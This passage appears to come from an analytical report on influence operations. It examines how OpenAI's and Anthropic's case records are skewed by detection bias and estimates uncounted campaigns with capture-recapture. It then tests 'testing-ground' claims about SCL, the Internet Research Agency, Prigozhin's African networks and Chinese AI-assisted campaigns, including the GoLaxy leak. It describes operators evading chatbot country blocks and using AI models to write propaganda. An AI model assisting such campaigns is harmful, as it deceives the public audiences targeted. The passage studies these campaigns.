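Other records cover the same field under different rules. Applying those rules to the 26 cases shows their effect most clearly.

The European Union's category of foreign information manipulation and interference covers state and non-state actors but not purely domestic campaigns. Applying it would clearly exclude only the Philippine, Bangladeshi and Kenyan cases, which targeted East Asia, South Asia and Africa. The United States would keep all ten of its cases and look slightly more like the main target.

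Counting only operations by foreign states and their proxies would change the results more. At most 19 cases, the Russian, Chinese, Iranian and Emirati ones, would qualify. That count is generous because it includes Stop News, which OpenAI thinks a marketing company ran and for which it names no state client. The United States would lose one of its ten cases, East Asia two of six, and South Asia one of two.

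Academic datasets have the same problem. *Trends in Foreign Influence Efforts*, an early Princeton dataset by Martin and Shapiro, counted only content made to look as if it came from the target country. That rule would exclude the work for Russia's broadcaster RT, which airs under its own name, and probably the Burke Institute's website, which claimed to be based in Israel while attacking France and Germany. It would include the Central African radio station, where Russians presented their scripts as local journalism.

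Mugurtay and colleagues counted 48 states behind the networks that Meta removed, whereas the 26 AI cases trace back to nine countries, one network spread across several countries and one exile movement. The periods and units differ, so the gap is weak evidence about whether fewer governments are active now. But a country can be missing from the AI companies' reports and still have a history of running fake accounts on Facebook.

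Where the records overlap, they mostly match on who is involved. Meta described the network behind Uncle Spam in 2022, three years before OpenAI banned the network's ChatGPT accounts. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had already identified some of the videos that Nine-emdash Line shared, and the Philippine news site Philstar independently found part of the same network.

Researchers can agree on who is behind an operation but disagree about its impact. OpenAI lowered its impact rating for Stop News from Category Three to Two after VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and other researchers showed that the operation's partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to place material on those sites without the administrators' knowledge. Most of the other 23 ratings rest on one company's judgment,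 with no such outside check.

### What the lists leave out

Both companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic favours novel ones. A campaign that repeats a known method in a new country is unlikely to be included, even though it would show that the method is spreading.

Counting cases also ignores their size, since each gets one row in the table. The Kenyan case was one person generating posts in batches of 50. In the Chinese "cyber special operations" case, one province alone had 300 operators, and one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, according to the ChatGPT user whose reports revealed the operation.

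Some operators spread their work across several companies' products. No Bell's operator asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's model, Gemini, and to modify a picture that Gemini had apparently generated. The picture then became the banner of a Facebook Page, so the operation was split among OpenAI, Google and Meta. In Bangladesh, the operator used Claude to write image prompts. Claude doesn't generate images, so the pictures probably came from another company's model.

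Nobody outside an operation can see the models its operators run on their own machines. According to the Chinese user's reports, teams in the province had tried the open models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which anyone can download. The online content that OpenAI matched to those reports apparently did not come from ChatGPT. OpenAI knows about the operation, and the table includes it under China, only because this user asked for help planning a campaign and polishing status reports.

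Paperwork also exposed Dark Clark. Bot Mutiny notes that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators make campaign content with ChatGPT. The record therefore over-represents operators who use American chatbots for office work. OpenAI blocks access from Russia and China, and Anthropic blocks it from Iran, so operators in those countries also had to be willing to get around the block.

### Equal activity, unequal detection

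Detection bias is the distortion that arises when investigators watch some places, languages or platforms more closely than others. Suppose, for example, that operators run 100 campaigns in each of two regions, and investigators find 40% of those in region A and 10% of those in region B.

| Invented numbers | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that took place | 100 | 100 |
| Share detected | 40% | 10% |
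| Campaigns in the public record | 40 | 10 |

Suppose operators run 100 campaigns in each of two regions, and investigators find 40% of those in A and 10% of those in B. The public record would contain four times as many campaigns in A, although the two regions are equally busy. Even if operators ran twice as many campaigns in B, the record would still contain 40 from A and only 20 from B. Changes over time are just as misleading. If B's investigators improved and found 20% instead of 10%, B's recorded total would double without any increase in campaigns, and a newspaper could reasonably but wrongly report a surge.

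Dividing each recorded total by its detection rate would correct for uneven detection. For example, 40 recorded operations at a 40% detection rate and 10 at a 10% rate both imply a true total of 100. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes these rates, and they may not know them. The real count has ten cases for the United States and two for South Asia, which would be consistent with equal activity if investigators were five times as likely to find an operation aimed at Americans as one aimed at South Asians.

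Detection bias also hides campaigns that move from one place to another. Suppose the same operators run 100 campaigns in both regions, with the same detection rates, and that finding a campaign in one region doesn't help anyone find it in the other. The expected results are:

| Where investigators find the campaign | Calculation | Campaigns out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both regions | 0.4 × 0.1 | 4 |
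| Region A only | 0.4 × 0.9 | 36 |
| Region B only | 0.6 × 0.1 | 6 |
| Neither region | 0.6 × 0.9 | 54 |

All 100 campaigns ran in both places, but the record shows this for only four of them, and another 42 look local. Few documented campaigns appear in two countries, but this neither refutes nor supports the pilot claim, because the record would look much the same whether redeployment were routine or most campaigns were local. In practice, good investigators who find a campaign in one country look for it in others, which would raise the figure of four.

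The way some cases came to light suggests that the bias is real. Four of the reports credit an outside lead with starting the investigation. Leads from Meta prompted OpenAI to investigate No Bell and Uncle Spam. A tip from the research group INPACT led Anthropic to the Central African case, and a tip from OpenAI led it to the Kenyan one. Three of the four operations targeted Africa, including both of Anthropic's cases confined to a single African country. By contrast, Anthropic credits its own detections or investigations for the Malaysian, Bangladeshi, Iranian and Emirati cases. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that Africa's total depends heavily on outside tips.

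### Estimating how many operations nobody found

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing how many fish in a later catch are marked. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two lists of influence operations.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that company X lists 20 operations and company Y lists 15, and that three operations are on both lists. X has therefore found three of Y's 15, or 20%. If Y's list is a fair sample of all operations, X has found about 20% of the total as well. X's 20 operations are 20% of 100, so there are about 100 operations in all. The general formula is the size of one list times the size of the other, divided by the overlap:

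20 × 15 ÷ 3 = 100

The two companies together know of 20 + 15 − 3 = 32 distinct operations, which leaves about 68 that neither has found.

The estimate assumes that each company finds operations independently, and companies that share tips break this assumption. Suppose there are 100 operations, and X tells Y about three that Y had missed. Y investigates and adds them, so its list grows to 18 and the overlap grows to six. The formula now gives 20 × 18 ÷ 6 = 60, down from 100, although the number of operations hasn't changed. Tips increase the share of Y's list that X has also found, which makes X's list look more complete than it is, so the formula underestimates how many operations nobody found.

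The estimate will also be too low if clumsy campaigns are easy for both companies to catch and careful ones are hard for both, because the overlap will then be large. Operations that use only private models can't appear on either list, so the formula can't count them. An estimate of 100 would mean 100 operations of the kind these companies could have caught.

Other errors push the estimate up. Companies give the same operation different names, and if analysts miss one of the three matches, the estimate becomes 20 × 15 ÷ 2 = 150. Matches can easily be missed. OpenAI realised that an operation Anthropic exposed in 2025 came from the actor behind its own earlier case "A2Z" only after Anthropic had published enough detail. A company might also skip a case because a rival has already covered it, which would make the overlap look smaller than it is.

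When the overlap is small, the estimate is fragile even if every assumption holds. With four shared operations instead of three, it would be 75. The problem is worst where companies find few operations, which is also where the estimate would be most useful. If each company independently finds 40 of 100 operations in region A, about 16 should be on both lists, which is enough for a usable estimate. If each finds only ten of 100 in region B, the expected overlap is one, and there is about a one-in-three chance of no overlap, in which case the formula would require dividing by zero.

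The real lists have that problem, because none of Anthropic's nine cases is recognisably the same operation as one of OpenAI's 17. Looser matching would produce one overlap. Lautman reports possible links between Dark Clark and the network of Yevgeny Prigozhin, Wagner's late founder, and Anthropic traced the Central African operation to Wagner's former influence branch. If those counted as a match, the formula would give 17 × 9 ÷ 1 = 153, but that number would rest on a single uncertain connection between operations on different continents.

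Companies could make the method more useful by stating how every investigation began, as they already do for some cases. Analysts could then remove the tipped cases from the receiving company's list before comparing the lists. In the invented example, removing the three operations that X passed on returns Y's list to 15, the overlap to three, and the estimate to 100.

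## Testing-ground claims before generative AI

The testing-ground claim spread widely after March 2018, when Christopher Wylie revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook data on millions of people. Cambridge Analytica was the American brand of SCL Group, a British firm that, by its own account, had run election campaigns abroad since 1994. SCL worked in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean before it worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, so the earlier work looked like a test run for that campaign. Others later made similar claims about the Internet Research Agency, Russia's original troll farm, and about the African operations of its funder, Yevgeny Prigozhin.

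Few of these cases meet all four conditions for a pilot: the operators chose the place for testing, they measured the results, they later redeployed what they had tested, and the gap before redeployment was long enough for others to act.

### "Petri dish" and "patient zero"

Wylie, who had been SCL's research director, made the claim most fully in an interview with Maria Ressa, head of the Philippine news site Rappler. He said countries with weak regulation and widespread corruption offered "an ideal petri dish type situation", where SCL could try a technique without much risk of getting caught and, if it worked, "port" it to other countries. He said the company had done this in Southeast Asia, Africa and the Caribbean before turning to the West.

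The phrase "patient zero" came from Katie Harbath, a Facebook executive who spoke in Germany in 2018 about protecting elections. She called Rodrigo Duterte's victory in the Philippines the beginning, followed by Brexit, Trump's nomination and the US election. *Curing "Patient Zero"* (2021), a book chapter on Philippine politics, argues that the label obscures the long history of economic and political inequality that let disinformation flourish there.

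Wylie's "petri dish" implies that someone was running an experiment, while Harbath's "patient zero" describes only the order of events. Ressa repeated "patient zero" but wrote that the use of social media in the 2016 Philippine campaign had seemed homegrown. She thought that changed in July, after the election, when online attacks began to accompany Duterte's war on drugs.

### SCL's campaigns in order

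Wylie's own testimony suggests limits on what SCL could have tested before 2013. In the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), he told British MPs that SCL had no data assets before he joined in June 2013. SCL acquired them through Ripon, a project in which AggregateIQ, a small Canadian company, wrote campaign software for American elections.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
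| Spring 2010 | SCL runs the "Do So!" campaign in Trinidad and Tobago |
| March 2013 | Uhuru Kenyatta, SCL's reported client, wins Kenya's presidential election |
| June 2013 | Wylie joins SCL |
| Early 2014 | SCL commissions Ripon for the US midterm elections |
| Autumn 2014 | SCL receives Facebook-derived data on about 2.1 million US voters |
| March 2015 | Nigeria votes |
| Mid-April 2016 | AggregateIQ starts work for Vote Leave in Britain |
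| 9 May 2016 | The Philippines elects Duterte |
| 23 June 2016 | Britain votes to leave the EU |
| November 2016 | The United States elects Trump |
| August 2017 | Kenya votes again, with SCL reportedly working for Kenyatta |

Data-driven targeting, the method that made Cambridge Analytica famous, appeared in the United States before the Nigerian, Philippine and second Kenyan elections, so those three campaigns could not have been its first trial. The campaigns in Trinidad and in the first Kenyan election came before it, but they used older methods.

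The list of SCL's countries also fits a company selling its services in many places better than one running a series of experiments. The Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's interim report, *Disinformation and ‘fake news’* (2018), lists 27 countries that SCL executives or former employees had mentioned, including Germany, Italy and Australia. Alexander Nix, who ran SCL's election work and later Cambridge Analytica, told the committee that the firm sometimes took on eight to ten elections a year.

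### Trinidad and Tobago, Kenya and Nigeria

The "Do So!" campaign used graffiti, billboards and music videos to encourage young Trinidadians to cross their arms and refuse to take part in politics. In a secret recording, Nix boasted that it kept young Afro-Trinidadians from voting, while young people of Indian descent, among whom SCL's client was more popular, voted as their parents told them to. Sven Hughes, the former SCL elections chief who devised the campaign, denies that it targeted voters by race. But Delić and Bassant, who investigated the campaign for the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and Trinidad's Guardian Media, obtained an SCL polling report that describes a focus on Afro-Trinidadian voters.

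Their investigation also changed what was known about the campaign's purpose. Jack Warner, a FIFA vice-president and opposition politician, agreed to fund it to show his party what SCL could do. Emails record payments of $62,000 for SCL and $15,000 for a licence fee. SCL hoped to win a contract worth $4 million or $5 million for the country's general election. "Do So!" was therefore a trial in the sense that a vendor was demonstrating its product to a local buyer. SCL failed to win the contract because Nix got into a shouting match with the party's leader, Kamla Persad-Bissessar, and had to leave the meeting under escort. Her party won the election anyway, and Cambridge Analytica's political arm later took credit for the result on its website.

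Other Caribbean campaigns had a commercial motive too. OCCRP's *A Faustian Pact* reports allegations that Christian Kalin, chairman of the citizenship firm Henley & Partners, arranged funding for SCL campaigns in 2009 and 2010 to bring sympathetic politicians to power. The committee heard that Kalin's firm stood to gain exclusive rights to sell the countries' passports. That would have been reason enough to work in small Caribbean states, even if the methods could not be used elsewhere.

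A later project in Trinidad comes closer to Wylie's description. He gave the committee contracts and emails about work for the country's minister of national security. The work involved finding a way to get raw data from internet providers and monitor what the whole population was browsing. Wylie believed this was illegal in Trinidad and said that it certainly would have been in Britain. AggregateIQ worked on the project and later built Ripon, so some of the same people moved from the Trinidad project to the American campaigns. But those campaigns relied on voter files, purchased consumer data and a Facebook quiz app, so they apparently did not use the method planned for Trinidad.

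Evidence about Kenya is thinner. Reactionary International, a secondary source, describes a reported SCL study of 47,000 people that helped Kenyatta win in 2013 and 2017. Such surveys are routine in election work. The 2017 campaign came after Brexit and Trump's victory, so it could have drawn on lessons from Britain or America rather than the reverse.

The most serious allegations concern Nigeria. Wylie said that SCL's team hired the Israeli intelligence firm Black Cube to hack the opposition candidate Muhammadu Buhari in 2015, and that AggregateIQ distributed videos of murders to intimidate voters. Nix told the committee that SCL had never worked with Black Cube, though he had told an undercover reporter that it had. AggregateIQ said that SCL had asked it to promote such a video and that it had refused.

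According to SCL's promotional material, the firm tried to reduce opposition turnout in Nigeria instead of winning over swing voters. It had local religious figures hold anti-election rallies in opposition strongholds on polling day. The tactic resembles "Do So!" and the Trump campaign's approach in the United States, where Channel 4 News reported in 2020 that a campaign database had marked 3.5 million Black Americans for "Deterrence". These similarities are the best evidence that SCL carried an idea between countries, but discouraging an opponent's supporters is an old tactic, and the Nigerian material doesn't describe the rallies as practice for an American election.

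### The Philippines

Wylie had little direct knowledge of the Philippines. He told Ressa that he had not worked there, and he had given notice at SCL in July 2014, well before Duterte's campaign. One of his arguments was that the company had obtained Facebook data on more people in the Philippines than in any other country except the United States. The totals were 1.2 million people in the Philippines and 70.6 million in the United States, according to Rappler's report on the interview.

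Those figures are weak evidence of a Philippine experiment because of how the data was collected. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, built a quiz app that gathered data on its users and their Facebook friends. About 300,000 people used it, and Facebook estimated that it reached up to 87 million. A Filipino could therefore be in the total because a friend in another country had taken the quiz. The Philippines accounted for about 1.4% of the people affected, and the data Kogan passed to SCL concerned American voters.

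SCL claimed on its website to have rebranded an unnamed client in the Philippines as a tough, decisive politician by focusing on crime, a description that seemed to fit Duterte. The South China Morning Post's *The connections between Philippine President Rodrigo Duterte and Cambridge Analytica* first treated the page as covering the 2016 campaign, then corrected the page's date to 31 December 2014. Quartz obtained SCL documents with Philippine case studies from about 2013. The claim therefore predated Duterte's presidential campaign and may have referred to someone else.

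Nix met members of Duterte's team in late 2015. One of them, Pompee La Viña, denied working with SCL but said a talk by Nix had influenced the campaign's social media strategy. If so, the Philippine campaign learned from a firm already working in American elections. Istratehiya, the company SCL apparently listed as its local office, said the two companies had only held exploratory talks. In another case, ABS-CBN's *Bongbong Marcos requested Cambridge Analytica to rebrand family image* quotes former employee Brittany Kaiser as saying that Nix saw the request as a big financial opportunity. Marcos denied making the request.

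The dates also leave no time for the Philippine election to have served as a pilot for Vote Leave. AggregateIQ began working for Vote Leave in mid-April 2016, more than three weeks before Filipinos voted, and the Brexit referendum came only 45 days after the Philippine election. The Philippine results could have affected at most the last weeks of the British campaign.

A local industry explains Duterte's online campaign better than the testing-ground claim does. In the Carnegie Council's *Fake News in the Philippines, with Jonathan Corpus Ong* (2018), Ong, who interviewed people in the trade, identifies advertising and public relations professionals as the campaign's chief architects. AsiaGlobal Online says Duterte, an outsider candidate, relied on social media to save money. The Influence Industry Project's *Influence Campaigns in the Philippines* cites an estimate of $200,000 for his social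 media campaign and says the trade was worth about 1.5 billion pesos, or €45.6 million, by 2022. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, warned that Filipino operators might start selling their services abroad.

### What the official inquiries found

No official inquiry set out to determine whether SCL used poorer countries as laboratories. The parliamentary committee found it hard to believe Nix's explanation that he had exaggerated to win a client. But it said it had neither the remit nor the capacity to investigate SCL's foreign campaigns, and asked the government to make sure the National Crime Agency investigated them.

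Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had better evidence but asked a narrower question. It seized or reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. In its final letter, the ICO (2020) concluded that SCL had mostly used common methods and free software, and that SCL's own staff doubted some of the company's public claims. SCL tried many kinds of predictive model to see which worked best, but the documented testing was done on a computer, and most of the data SCL held was about Americans. If the methods were already widely available, SCL had less reason to develop them secretly in Trinidad or Kenya.

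The letter also weakened the claim that SCL brought its methods to Britain. The office found no involvement in the EU referendum beyond early enquiries and a limited analysis of UK Independence Party membership data. Kogan's data could not have been used because it related to American voters. Byline Times (2020) objected that newspapers were presenting a limited letter as proof that the Leave campaigns had done nothing wrong. The criticism is fair, but the letter is still strong evidence about Cambridge Analytica's role.

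AggregateIQ is the firmer link between the American and British campaigns. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of AggregateIQ Data Services Ltd* (2019) found that the company had worked with SCL on American campaigns from 2014 to 2016. For Vote Leave, AggregateIQ showed advertisements to different groups on Facebook and measured how well each message did, as it had for SCL. The company reused its method, but it took that method from one rich country to another and tested the British messages on British voters.

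### The Internet Research Agency

The Internet Research Agency did take up languages in the order that the testing claim predicts. The agency opened in St Petersburg in 2013, and its staff first wrote in Russian, praising the government and attacking opponents such as Alexei Navalny. Ukraine soon became a major subject. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, the agency's accounts posted tens of thousands of tweets within days, many blaming Kyiv.

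In October 2018, Twitter released about nine million tweets from the agency's 3,841 known accounts. In *Who Let the Trolls Out?*, Zannettou and colleagues (2019) found that just over half of the tweets were in Russian and just over a third in English. Russian dominated in 2014 and 2015, and English output was heaviest in 2016 and 2017. Twitter later corrected the archive, reassigning 228 accounts to a network in Venezuela. Some of the accounts were older than the agency.

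The peaks in output do not show when the agency began work in each language. Robert Mueller, the US special counsel, found that the agency had a department working on the United States by spring 2014, and two employees travelled there that June to gather information. The American project was therefore under way before the wave of tweets about the airliner. It began less than a year after the agency opened and overlapped with the work on Ukraine.

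The agency did redeploy the same operators, as the testing-ground claim requires. But the Kremlin cared about Russian and Ukrainian audiences in their own right, which is enough to explain why the agency attacked Navalny and defended the war in Ukraine. The earlier date of these operations suggests that the agency later reused its methods elsewhere, not that it began them as a trial.

The clearest account of operators testing a method and then reusing it comes from New York. The Russian business outlet RBC reported in 2017 that agency staff had used Facebook in 2015 to advertise free hot dogs at a set time and place. They watched through a public webcam as people turned up and found nothing there. The test showed them that they could draw Americans onto the street while working from St Petersburg, and they went on to organise political rallies. But the test took place in the country they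 meant to influence, so watching a smaller country would have given no warning.

Britain was not a testing ground for the US election, at least in advertising. Facebook told the parliamentary committee that the Internet Research Agency had spent about $463 on advertisements shown in Britain since January 2015, and only $0.97 during the Brexit referendum period. In the United States, the agency ran more than 3,000 advertisements in a campaign that reached 126 million people. The committee distrusted the British figures because Facebook had checked only accounts it had already identified in its American investigation and had left out unpaid posts. Even if Facebook missed a great deal, the agency had been working on the United States for two years by the time of the referendum.

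### Prigozhin's network in Africa

In October 2019 Facebook removed three networks that it linked to Prigozhin. They targeted Madagascar, the Central African Republic, Mozambique, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon, Sudan and Libya. The New York Times headline on the takedown was that Russia was testing new disinformation tactics in Africa. The operators had changed their approach. Local people ran some pages from their real accounts, which made the activity harder to distinguish from ordinary politics.

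A change of method in Africa does not mean that operators chose the continent as a place to test it. Prigozhin's companies had business there, including mining interests and security work by the Wagner Group. In Madagascar's 2018 presidential election, his operatives offered money to several candidates and switched to the eventual winner, Andry Rajoelina, late in the race. Leaked documents that the Guardian published in 2019 rated African countries from one to five by how closely each government cooperated with Prigozhin's organisation, with Madagascar, Sudan and the Central African Republic at the top. That rating would have helped a company decide where to expand, but would have been of little use to operators looking for a test site.

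### Troll work in Ghana and Nigeria

In March 2020, Facebook and Twitter exposed an operation in which people in Ghana and Nigeria ran accounts on behalf of people in Russia. The accounts' main audience was in the United States, and they posted about Black history, celebrity gossip and police violence. The staff in Ghana worked for a supposed human rights organisation near Accra. Facebook removed 49 accounts and 69 pages, along with 85 Instagram accounts that had about 265,000 followers, roughly 65% of them in the United States.

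Ghana and Nigeria were therefore a workplace rather than a testing ground. Operators had also used local staff in Madagascar and Mozambique, and may have learned from that. But the Ghanaian work began in 2019, while the African networks were still active, so there was little time for one to serve as a planned trial for the other. English-speaking staff, lower wages and accounts not directly traceable to Russia are simpler reasons to hire there, and none depends on how Ghanaians or Nigerians would respond to the posts.

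## Chinese campaigns in Taiwan, Hong Kong and the Philippines

Taiwan is the most prominent supposed testing ground of the AI period, and its own government made the claim. In the week of the 13 January 2024 election, Foreign Minister Joseph Wu told reporters that China wanted to use Taiwan "as a test ground". According to The Washington Times (2024), Wu added that if China managed to shape the result, it would try its tactics on other countries. China apparently failed to do so, since William Lai of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which Beijing regards as pro-independence, won the presidency.

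Lai's victory does not rule out a looser version of the claim, in which Chinese operators learned from AI methods that failed in Taiwan and then took better ones elsewhere. If that happened, the methods should have appeared in Taiwan first, and lessons from Taiwan should have shaped the later campaigns.

Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory, so it has reason to run campaigns there even if they teach it nothing about other countries. Its campaigns there predate generative AI. *China*, a country page by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, lists disruption of Taiwan's 2020 election among the aims of Chinese accounts that Twitter removed. FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) cites research by the Taiwanese group Doublethink Lab on content farms, sites that mass-produce articles, aimed at the same vote. Much of the material from 2023 was also too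 local to reuse elsewhere. During an egg shortage, for example, many messages urged Taiwanese people to buy eggs, which pushed prices up further and made the government look incompetent.

### Microsoft's forecast

Microsoft's *Same targets, new playbooks* (April 2024) made the most specific prediction about where Chinese AI content would go after Taiwan. Its analysts expected Chinese cyber and influence actors to work toward targeting the coming elections in India, South Korea and the United States, where China would "at a minimum, create and amplify AI-generated content that benefits their positions". They thought such content had little effect on audiences but might work better later.

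Press coverage turned this into a claim that Taiwan was a pilot. Taipei Times (2024) reported Microsoft as saying that China would target the three elections after a "dry run" in Taiwan, but that phrase does not appear in Microsoft's report. The company did write that it had never before seen a state use AI content to try to influence a foreign election, but this describes only what Microsoft had noticed and doesn't explain why the operators chose Taiwan. The three countries it listed were simply large democracies about to vote.

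| Country | Vote in 2024 | Relevant Chinese activity | Result for the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10 April | Hundreds of Korean-language posts in 2023 about Japan's release of nuclear wastewater | Unproven, since these posts came before the forecast |
| India | 19 April to 1 June | Two networks that Meta disclosed in 2023 and early 2024 | Right about China's interest, unproven for the election |
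| United States | 5 November | Attempts to meddle in some local races | Partly right |

The American case supports the forecast less than it appears to. Former US officials told the New York Times that China largely stayed out of the presidential vote, which most readers of the forecast would have had in mind. The Strategist's *Beijing’s online influence operations along the India–China border* describes one network that criticised India's government and army over the border, and a related one that invented a Sikh activist movement called Operation K. Both focused on disputes that would have existed without an election. South Korea voted six days after Microsoft published the forecast, so it had almost no time to use the warning.

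The wording also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. In a shorter summary, *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* (2024), Microsoft predicted only that China would produce AI content to "benefit its interests", which Chinese operators were already doing for American readers.

### Which country came first

The operators who used AI to target Taiwan's election campaign had already used it on other countries, so even a perfect forecast would not have shown that Taiwan was a pilot. Most of the evidence concerns Spamouflage, a long-running pro-China network that Microsoft calls Storm-1376 and that Meta has attributed to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The dates below are the earliest documented, so the actual start dates may be earlier.

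| Date | Main audience | Material |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2023 | Several countries | Videos with AI-generated news anchors |
| Summer 2023 | United States | AI memes on divisive domestic issues |
| August 2023 | Readers of at least 31 languages | AI images of the Hawaii wildfires, which the posts blamed on a US "weather weapon" |
| August 2023 | Japan, South Korea and others | Wastewater content with signs of AI generation |
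| By October 2023 | Canada | Doctored videos of a Chinese dissident, aimed at members of parliament |
| By December 2023 | Taiwan | AI memes of Lai, then fake audio of another politician on election day |
| 2024 | Philippines | A deepfake of President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. taking drugs |
| By August 2025 | Philippines | Posts written with OpenAI's models |
| October 2025 | Japan | Memes against the politician Sanae Takaichi |
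| Late 2025 | United States | Comments and cartoons on technology and tariffs |

Americans saw this material at least several months before the surge in Taiwan. Microsoft's *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* warned in September 2023 that China had spent the previous year developing AI images meant to mimic American voters.

In the Taiwan case, the use of AI in an election and the fake audio look new, though the videos of the dissident in Canada had already attributed false statements to a real person. On polling day Spamouflage posted recordings in which Terry Gou, the founder of the electronics maker Foxconn, appeared to endorse a presidential candidate. Gou had left the race in November and endorsed nobody. YouTube removed the clips before many people heard them, so the operators can have learned little about how voters would react.

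Other details suggest that the campaigns were not careful experiments. The memes of Lai, which counted down the days until voters could remove the DPP, used the simplified characters of mainland China, whereas Taiwan uses traditional ones. The same AI news anchor appeared in videos for Taiwan and in videos that blamed the United States and India for unrest in Myanmar, but nothing suggests that one set of videos was a trial for the other.

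The best evidence of Chinese audience research comes from the United States. Accounts that began posing as Americans in early 2023 asked their followers whether they agreed with a policy or supported a candidate. Microsoft thought the operators might be studying which issues divided the voters they meant to influence, though they might only have wanted replies.

### The GoLaxy documents

Showing that a campaign is a pilot requires evidence from inside the operation, and a leak from the Beijing data company GoLaxy provides some. The state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company. An employee apparently unhappy with pay and conditions leaked 399 pages of slides, software specifications and sales plans, which Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed in August 2025. Most of the files are undated. The dated ones come mainly from 2020, 2022 and 2023, according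 to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025).

The files include scripts in which GoLaxy's team pitches a "smart propaganda" system called GoPro to the academy's leaders. The talk probably dates from 2020, because the speaker describes Hong Kong's national security law, in force since June of that year, as recent. The team says it picked out more than 3,000 people active in the debate and over 100 opinion leaders from 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users. It also claims to have hundreds of humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram that can post, comment and repost automatically. The New York Times reports that the company then pushed messages playing down opposition to the law.

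One version of the pitch lists Hong Kong, Taiwan, the US election and India's border conflict together as subjects on which GoPro was already supporting government departments. If the list is accurate, the company was working on all of them at about the same time, so Hong Kong may not have been a trial run for Taiwan.

The most detailed material on Taiwan comes from late 2023. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which summarises Doublethink Lab's analysis, describes a company's weekly report covering 634,448 online items from 25 November to 1 December. The company held profiles of 170 politicians and about 23 million household registration records. In December it recommended messages that could exploit divisions among Taiwanese voters, and it planned at least 100 virtual personas able to converse in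 Mandarin, Taiwanese Hoklo and English. Its listed clients included the Taiwan Affairs Office and the Chinese military's psychological warfare base opposite the island. Both focus on Taiwan, so the work did not depend on its usefulness against other countries.

The files show data collection on the United States but no campaign there. GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, by the New York Times' count, and of more than 2,000 other political and public figures. Doublethink Lab instead describes an American election template covering every member of the 117th Congress, along with 5,000 journalists and about 20,000 companies. The two accounts may be different readings of the number 117. If Doublethink Lab is right, the template probably dates from that Congress's term, January 2021 to January 2023, and GoLaxy would then have begun preparing for the United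 States well before it wrote its messages for the 2024 Taiwanese election. Former US officials saw no evidence that the company ran an influence operation in the United States.

How much of this happened as the files describe is uncertain. The evidence is strongest on who GoLaxy's customers were. Former officials said American spy agencies had information confirming that the company worked for China's intelligence and internal security services. Doublethink Lab is confident that GoLaxy operated four social media accounts, partly because GoLaxy engineers followed or befriended two of them, but that is far fewer than the hundreds in the pitch. The New York Times could not establish whether GoPro had automatically written or distributed any propaganda in Taiwan, and Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived* (2025) states only that GoLaxy "apparently deployed" campaigns there and in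 Hong Kong. The company denied running a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections.

The claims of success come from people asking for money. In *The GoLaxy Revelations*, a podcast discussion (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025), Benson said that the GoLaxy documents presented Hong Kong and Taiwan as a sort of proof of concept, but that nobody had independently measured the effects. A proof of concept for a buyer is closer to a vendor's demonstration than to a pilot. The GoLaxy team told the academy that it had taken only the first step of a long march and that building convincing bots at scale took a lot of resources.

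The firm probably tested its tools mainly in mainland China. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) traces GoLaxy's business to software, on sale by 2009, that helped Chinese officials monitor and steer complaints at home. Thousands of government offices at all levels sustain the wider industry, and courts, hospitals and tax bureaus are among the regular buyers. Many customers want coverage of Western platforms because Chinese citizens and the diaspora use them, and a local scandal can start there. Ohlberg adds that tools built for a censored internet may work poorly abroad, and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing in 2026. An analyst looking for early versions of these tools would learn more from Chinese procurement notices than from Taiwanese social media.

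### A prompt left in a post

In 2026 researchers caught a Chinese content farm using AI to adapt an article for Taiwan. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes an instruction to the AI model that somebody had pasted into the post by mistake. The model was to rewrite the article for a Taiwanese audience in traditional characters, keep the history accurate and stay within 500 words. The operators deleted the line within two minutes, but a team led by the political scientist Austin Wang found it in the post's editing history.

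The instruction is good evidence that the operators wanted to reach Taiwan in particular, because the prompt named a Taiwanese audience. Traditional characters alone could also have been meant for Hong Kong. The instruction does little to show that Taiwan was a pilot for campaigns elsewhere, because at least in this case the operators were adapting an existing article, perhaps one written for mainland readers. A prompt to adapt a successful Taiwanese article for Koreans or Americans would be much stronger evidence of a pilot.

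Later campaigns against Taiwan also focused on local subjects, whatever tools they used. After war with Iran broke out in 2026, TikTok videos with AI anchors posing as Taiwanese broadcasters warned of gas shortages and blamed the DPP, according to Taipei Times. Meta removed another China-based network that March. Its operators had disguised their location with Taiwanese internet addresses and spent $15,000 on advertisements, and they appear to have coordinated the accounts by hand. If AI methods had started in Taiwan and then moved to other countries, operators would probably not be running Taiwanese campaigns by hand two years later, though different teams may work differently.

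### The Philippines

The Philippines and China have disputed the South China Sea for decades, and Chinese campaigns in the country have changed with its politics. In 2020 Meta and the research firm Graphika exposed Facebook accounts that supported Rodrigo Duterte, who was then president and friendly to Beijing. After Marcos took office and relations with China worsened, Chinese operators attacked him and promoted his rival, Vice President Sara Duterte.

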